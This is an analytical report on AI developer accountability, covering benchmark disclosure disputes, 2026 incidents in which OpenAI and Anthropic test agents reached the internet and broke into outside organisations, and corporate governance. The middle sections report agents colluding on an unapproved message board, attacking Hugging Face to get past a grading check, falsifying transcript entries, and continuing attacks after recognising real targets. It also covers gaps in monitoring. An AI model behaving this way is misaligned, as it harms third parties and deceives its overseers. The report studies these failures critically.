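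Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented an earlier announcement. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It had asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3, and OpenAI bears much of the blame for that delay. But Epoch acknowledges that the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so it was Epoch's own fault that they weren't told. Besiroglu had also cited a set of held-back problems as a safeguard before that set existed, according to a correction quoted in *bruce's Shortform*.

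There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but a developer that can see a test could also benefit by using it to choose between versions of a model. Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also started work on completing the held-back set, which is the more valuable change because it lets Epoch check OpenAI's results on problems whose solutions no developer has seen.

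### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

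They object that a score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so the best of several scores will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

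LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but the objection is that a developer can pick out favourable noise. LMArena's better reply was that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also showed that the much larger gains in the researchers' simulation depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen. The researchers also report that simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

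The two sides also disagree about favouritism. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could run private tests. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew. The paper acknowledges that several of these researchers work for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and thought they appeared too rarely. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

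I think LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the statistical bias, but not about secrecy. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that its first response didn't address the unpublished scores, from which the public could have learned how consistently a company builds good models. Customers would want to know if Meta needed 27 attempts to get one high score.

LMArena had changed several rules by September 2025. It now marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Its first proposal was less strict and covered only developers testing more than ten versions at once. Singh and colleagues had found that LMArena quietly dropped 205 of 243 models, and it now keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test as many versions as the system can handle, and LMArena sends the results of those private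 tests only to the developer.

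## How did developers handle their agents' break-ins in 2026?

Developers also have to decide what to tell people when their models do damage outside the company. Between January and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least six outside organisations. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own.) Neither company intended this, and both found out only afterwards. Five of the six cases happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers run with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do.

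### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of text as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI used only for internal research did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, also took part, running with reduced safeguards.

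Hugging Face made the attack public first, on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company described an intrusion by AI agents and said it had told law enforcement but did not know which model powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, the company had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

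In that first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but many readers would have taken it to mean that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face, which it had not. OpenAI also described the experimental model as "pre-release", then added a week later that it had never intended to release it. A company that publishes within a day will get some things wrong, and OpenAI dated its updates, so this correction counts little against it. The sentence about internal discovery is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew how it had made the connection to the attack.

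### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all involving test environments from a contractor called Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

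In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

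Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). This is partly right, because Claude did not have to break out of anything and had been given false information about where it was. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on, which the faulty set-up doesn't explain. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 also went further than it should have, regardless of what it believed about its surroundings.

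Anthropic's first search missed some runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic says that it had relied on AI agents for the search, and that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across another set of tests with internet access. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed the January case on 9 September, after widening its search to 481 million transcripts and finding no other cases. SecurityWeek reports only that Anthropic found no further cases "of comparable or greater severity", so there may have been milder ones.

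### How long did the victims wait?

A disclosure lag is the time from an event, or from the developer's discovery of it, until the developer tells those affected or the public. Its length can vary greatly with the starting point, as another OpenAI case shows.

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, 44 to 74 of those days passed before it knew and 10 to 40 passed after. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but to shorten the second, OpenAI only had to contact the government sooner.

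| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 10 September | – |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | No date from OpenAI; Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
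| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but Anthropic could reach only two | None mentioned | 30 July by Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth organisation | January | August | By 9 September | None mentioned | 9 September by Anthropic |

A dash marks a missing date. Medicare is a government scheme, so OpenAI's report to the government was also its notice to the victim.

Some of Anthropic's victims waited longer after the break-in to be told than Medicare did. An organisation that Claude broke into on 30 April would have waited 88 days to hear about it, and the January case took more than seven months to become public. Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three cases three days after discovering the break-ins, and those days included a weekend. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, so OpenAI's delay in telling Medicare is out of line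 with its own earlier conduct.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face while it was still working out what had happened, though it might have wanted to confirm what its agents had done before alarming a government about a health system. Early notice still matters most to the victim, who can change passwords and check records only after hearing of the problem. In Sydney, OpenAI admitted that its response had been "not good enough".

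OpenAI's technical report of 26 August does not mention Medicare. If OpenAI already knew about the portal by then, it published a long account of one break-in and omitted another. If it found out in the last days of August, that criticism doesn't apply, but there was still a delay of at least ten days. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the exact date it found out.

Neither developer's account of its other cases mentions telling a government, though they may have done so privately. Governments need to know early because they can warn other organisations, and because one company's incident may reveal a weakness that several share.

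### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that misbehave, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had access to over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' step-by-step reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

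OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data, and on the last visit it gave them a far more complete set of transcripts. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted only a quick endorsement could have stopped after the first visit.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board and that some 700 of them later joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to help the group.

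Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that marked their answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the program would also check how they had found them. They attacked a real company to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

This finding conflicts with OpenAI's account of why the agents broke in. In July OpenAI said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions, and its August technical report still described them as trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the marking program worked. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

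The two reports also differ on whether the records are reliable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples they noticed were small experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". It may have meant a different set of logs, or only what happened during training. The investigators could not address the discrepancy because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI should explain the discrepancy, since any inquiry into an agent's behaviour depends on an accurate record of it.

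Wijk and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of their work. The transcripts were so long that they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the experimental model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they never discovered why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, although they stand by their conclusions.

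OpenAI's limits on the investigation's scope are a bigger problem for judging the company. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed a list of seven questions about the models and their behaviour. These limits excluded the warning signs in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network, how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI handled the incident, and whether its remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators write that they disclose any removal of information important to their conclusions.

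METR and Redwood's report is good evidence of what the agents did but contains very little about how OpenAI behaved. The Decoder reports that METR wants a full investigation of this kind of incident to trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thinks that could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood produced a useful first account in six days, but OpenAI remains the main source of information about its own mistakes.

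### Why did nobody stop the agents earlier?

OpenAI's account reflects poorly on the company, even without an outside check. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that, by this account, the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, where they found agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

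On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI removed the agents' access, rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

The decision in June is understandable. The test was supposed to make models hack, so staff would have expected alarms, and they believed the agents were in a sealed environment. Resuming on 7 July is much harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew agents had taken over part of its infrastructure.

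Poor communication made this worse. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board, although other staff had come across it in both May and June. OpenAI did tell the maker of the compromised software about the flaw on 6 July, a day after opening its investigation. It had a working procedure for reporting software flaws but no comparable one for reporting agents that were secretly cooperating.

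OpenAI also failed to monitor the tests properly. It was already using automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring. Even so, OpenAI made a mistake by not monitoring the tests in which models had the fewest safeguards and were instructed to attack things.

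The test's design gave the agents a reason to misbehave. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym had warned that some exercises might be impossible. OpenAI still gave the exercises to a model it had trained to be unusually persistent, and let some agents work for far longer than its public products allow. The agents' exact behaviour was hard to predict, but OpenAI could have foreseen that a persistent model with an impossible task would look for another way to pass.

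Anthropic's main failure was not checking that the test machines were cut off from the internet. The company accepts that checking properly beforehand or watching the logs during the tests could have revealed the problem. Nobody did either, so the error lasted for months.

The contractor Irregular was also involved in cases at Meta and Google, which points to a weakness across the industry. Few organisations can build realistic hacking tests, so it is reasonable for developers to hire the same specialist. But one mistaken assumption by that specialist about what a test machine can reach may then affect all of them. Developers remain responsible for checking the tests, because they supply the model and decide which safeguards to switch off. Anthropic accepted this in principle when it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

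### What did the companies change?

OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood's analysis, published the same day, is 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post that day it wrote that they "should have". After the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, "should have" is the fair description.

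OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests the model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an improvement on the June decision, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

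The plan is much weaker on telling outsiders about break-ins. OpenAI promises to clarify who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline. It reported the Medicare access 15 days after publishing the plan. OpenAI expects its engineers to judge an alarm within half an hour, so it could also promise to tell a victim within, say, three days of finding good evidence of a break-in. Anthropic did this in July, although it hadn't promised to.

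Both companies also reviewed old records. OpenAI searched millions of transcripts and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the experimental model, and that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through unapproved channels in training. Such reviews help developers fix their models, but OpenAI had much of this evidence before the attack and had not looked for it in this way.

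Regular misalignment reports would be more useful than reports published only after a scandal. To make the reports comparable, developers would need to list every serious incident, including those that caused no harm, with the kinds of dates shown in the table above. They would also need to state how many transcripts they searched and how, because Anthropic's first search of 141,006 runs seemed thorough but missed a break-in. Outsiders could then see whether developers were finding problems faster or only announcing more of them.

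### Learning, or not knowing?

On a favourable reading, these institutions learn from their mistakes. Both companies published embarrassing details, and Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence for this view. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Instead, it told the organisations within days and published soon afterwards.

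OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of candour. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in their records, so somebody would probably have identified OpenAI eventually. OpenAI's decision to share over a thousand transcripts with outsiders is stronger evidence, because nobody could have forced it to do that so quickly.

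The record more strongly supports the unfavourable reading, that the companies did not know what their own systems were doing. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when the two companies compared notes. Anthropic started looking for break-ins because of OpenAI's announcement, and found the January case because it was preparing material for METR. Without these outside prompts, some of the break-ins might still be unknown.

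Both readings can be true, because a company can be honest about the incidents it finds and still be bad at finding them. Its honesty is then of limited use, since it can report only what it discovers. Developers that have reported no break-ins therefore don't deserve much credit unless they can show that they searched for them.

OpenAI showed some sign of improvement. If the Press Trust of India is right about the cause of the September pause, another agent had got around internet restrictions during training, so the August changes had not made OpenAI's systems secure. But this time OpenAI stopped the work, unlike in June, when it saw similar behaviour.

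## Can boards and internal committees overrule management?

After the break-ins of 2026, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decided which work to stop and when to resume it. Both companies have unusual legal structures meant to let other people overrule those executives when safety and profit conflict. How well those people can do so depends largely on who has the power to dismiss them and who has the power to dismiss the executives.

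### Four legal forms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors and appointed the chief executive. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The first investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. The cap limited what investors could gain from a reckless decision, but only the nonprofit's board had the power to stop one.

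Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance not only shareholders' financial interests but also the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Shareholders normally still elect the directors, and only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. PBC status therefore protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, but does little to make them do so.

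Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a single share, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to act through the directors they choose.

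| Company and period | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can dismiss those directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to October 2025 | The nonprofit's board | Only the other directors |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | The company's board | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic, before its share listing | The company's board | The trust for four of the seven seats, shareholders for three |
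| Anthropic, since November 2026 | The company's board | The trust for a majority of seats, possibly with a limit on one; shareholders, with the founders holding most votes, for the rest |

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

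Some details emerged later. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Altman had allegedly led one director to believe, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever had also reportedly compiled a list of 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled OpenAI's executives.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Within three days of Altman's firing, it had offered jobs to him, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. About 95% of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board,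 and D'Angelo stayed.

Nobody had the legal power to dismiss the directors, yet three of the four who had voted against Altman lost their seats within days. Employees could threaten to leave, and Microsoft could credibly offer them jobs and the computing power they would need. The board could have refused, but it might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

The directors may simply have handled the dismissal badly. Sworn testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, partly supports this. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and he had not checked some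 of it with the people it concerned. He described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced.

Sutskever also testified that, after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI might collapse without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Her position was defensible, since the nonprofit had a duty to humanity, not to its subsidiary's survival. But employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company were unlikely to accept it. Better preparation might have won over some of them, but they would still have had financial reasons to want Altman back.

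The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It concluded that Altman's "conduct did not mandate removal", but also that the old board had acted within its discretion. The old board could therefore have had good reason to dismiss him without being obliged to. Altman rejoined the board after the investigation. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially, which may have discouraged critics from speaking.

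The crisis is good evidence that formal power over a chief executive can fail when staff and investors support him. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could block a dangerous model, because employees may be much less willing to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a leader they like.

### What the court decided

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" by building a business on it. He wanted both men removed from their posts, the restructuring undone, and over $130 billion paid to the nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had not promised to remain a nonprofit in return for Musk's donations, that he had pushed for a for-profit arm, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI.

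SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the former directors who had dismissed Altman testified at the three-week trial in Oakland. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict at once and dismissed his claims.

OpenAI won the case, but the jury never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission (Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Two law professors gave some evidence in their favour, testifying that they saw no problem with the for-profit entity OpenAI had formed in partnership with Microsoft (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that this would be difficult because the jury had decided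 a question of fact.

The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI followed its mission, but it shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a charity's promises. Musk had three years to bring his main claim, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about the plans for a for-profit business since 2017.

### The 2025 restructuring

State attorneys general, who supervise charities, had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. The revised restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, removed the cap on profits and gave the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the new company's shares.

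The attorneys general agreed not to oppose this on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
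- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who are not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On paper, the second condition is stricter than the duty of an ordinary PBC, whose directors must weigh safety against profit. Both conditions are also much harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment, because the attorneys general can go to court to enforce them. The conditions are probably the clearest case in the record of outsiders changing how a developer governs itself, and the attorneys general succeeded because OpenAI needed them not to object.

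The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's control over the company. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. To dismiss the company's directors, the Foundation would therefore have needed most of its own directors to vote against themselves. Two directors who sat only on the Foundation's board could object and demand information, but they could not outvote the rest. The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth, since its wealth depends largely on the value of its shares in the company. Its defenders can reply that a richer Foundation can do more good, but the same argument applies to almost any profitable release.

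### OpenAI's safety committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, has very different powers from the company's similarly named Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees.

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Altman, as a member. By that September he had left the committee, and Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on Altman's departure from the committee. His departure was a clear improvement, because a chief executive should not sit on the committee that reviews his own decisions.

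OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and advises whether its safeguards are good enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework gives the final decision to the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership can release a model against the group's advice and accept the remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework does not name the group's members. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leaders rotate through one-year terms and that Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, was in charge at the time.

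Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 Index recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the group. The case for keeping the override is that a staff committee can also be wrong, and somebody who answers to the board should take responsibility for the decision. But that person is also responsible for the company's revenue, and the group's members work for him. Their advice is likely to have the most influence when the company gives up little by following it.

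The directors' committee is a sensible remedy only if it learns about a disagreement before the release. OpenAI could require its leadership to send the advisory group's objections to the committee, and give the committee a few days to respond, before overruling the group. Management would still make the decision in most cases, but the directors would have a chance to intervene. A committee also can't act on problems that management has missed, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents were using before they attacked Hugging Face.

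### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. By October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. The fifth seat was vacant, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. None of the four is best known for work on AI safety, although the trust is meant to include that expertise.

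The trust has not always had a working majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. During those months, the trust's directors could not have dismissed him without another director's support. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

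It is also unclear how secure the trust is. Anthropic's charter, as loops reads it, allowed other shareholders to convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. But when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. It did not say how large. The trust agreement was not public, and on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, a *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. A provision for emergencies is reasonable, since trustees can also behave badly. But outsiders need to know the threshold to judge whether the trustees could survive a serious dispute with the company.

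Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause might have been an early test. Under the policy in force until February 2026, the board had to approve any changes after consulting the trust. The change went ahead, but the public record does not show whether the trust and its directors objected and lost or agreed that the promise was unworkable.

### What the share listing changed

Before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Anthropic created a special share for its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can decide. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that public shareholders cannot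 outvote the founders or the trust.

This gives Anthropic unusual protection from investors who might want it to release models faster. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned that its structure could lead to decisions against shareholders' financial interests (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' votes make his promise about business pressure more credible than it would be at an ordinary listed company.

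The same votes make it harder for anyone to overrule the founders, who include the chief executive and the president. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares, mostly outside investors, elected one director. The founders can now decide the election of every director the trust does not choose. The trust is therefore the main remaining check on management, and its hold on the board may be weaker than the usual description of "four of seven" suggests.

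According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's version of a news report, the trust elects only three directors outright, and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) confirms part of this, reporting that Anthropic used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. In the prospectus, Anthropic says that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of directors, which leaves room for an exception like the one for the seventh seat.

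If that account is right, the trust could not replace a majority of the board on its own. If it wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei for releasing an unsafe model, it could appoint three directors who agreed, but it would need a fourth vote. That vote would have to come from the seventh director, whom the trust could not remove without the committee's consent, or from one of the three directors whom the founders' votes had elected. The seventh director might well agree in a clear case, but the founders would have the advantage in a doubtful one.

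Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share has lapsed, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the trust's share. These rules may preserve the company's stated purpose, but directors could disagree widely about what it requires.

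Investors and suppliers can also exert pressure without votes, as Microsoft did in 2023. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic's cash reserves would cover a few months' delay, but a pause lasting years would be much harder, no matter who had the formal right to order it.

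### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs entirely to Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils that review its most capable models, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which of its bodies could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. One of the councils may have that power in practice, but this gives the public little reassurance if outsiders cannot tell which one. The reviewers recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and independent audits.

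Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman and controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. For years, Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, The Straits Times reports. xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and is now part of SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Elon Musk. The Index's reviewers found no procedure at xAI connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about deployment, so even a willing committee would have no clear rule to enforce.

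The Index's grades for governance and accountability are roughly B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and F for xAI. The grades also cover whistleblower protections, so they are only a rough guide to who can overrule management.

### Has any of these bodies stopped a release?

None of the withheld models in the public record is a clear example of a board or internal committee overruling management. Anthropic's management presented the restriction of Claude Mythos as its own decision, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. When safety staff raised concerns about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, Amodei ordered more tests himself. In each case, management may have acted partly because it expected a board or committee to object.

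In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India before getting the required approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. OpenAI's directors learned of the test only later. The *New York Times* reported it in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it.

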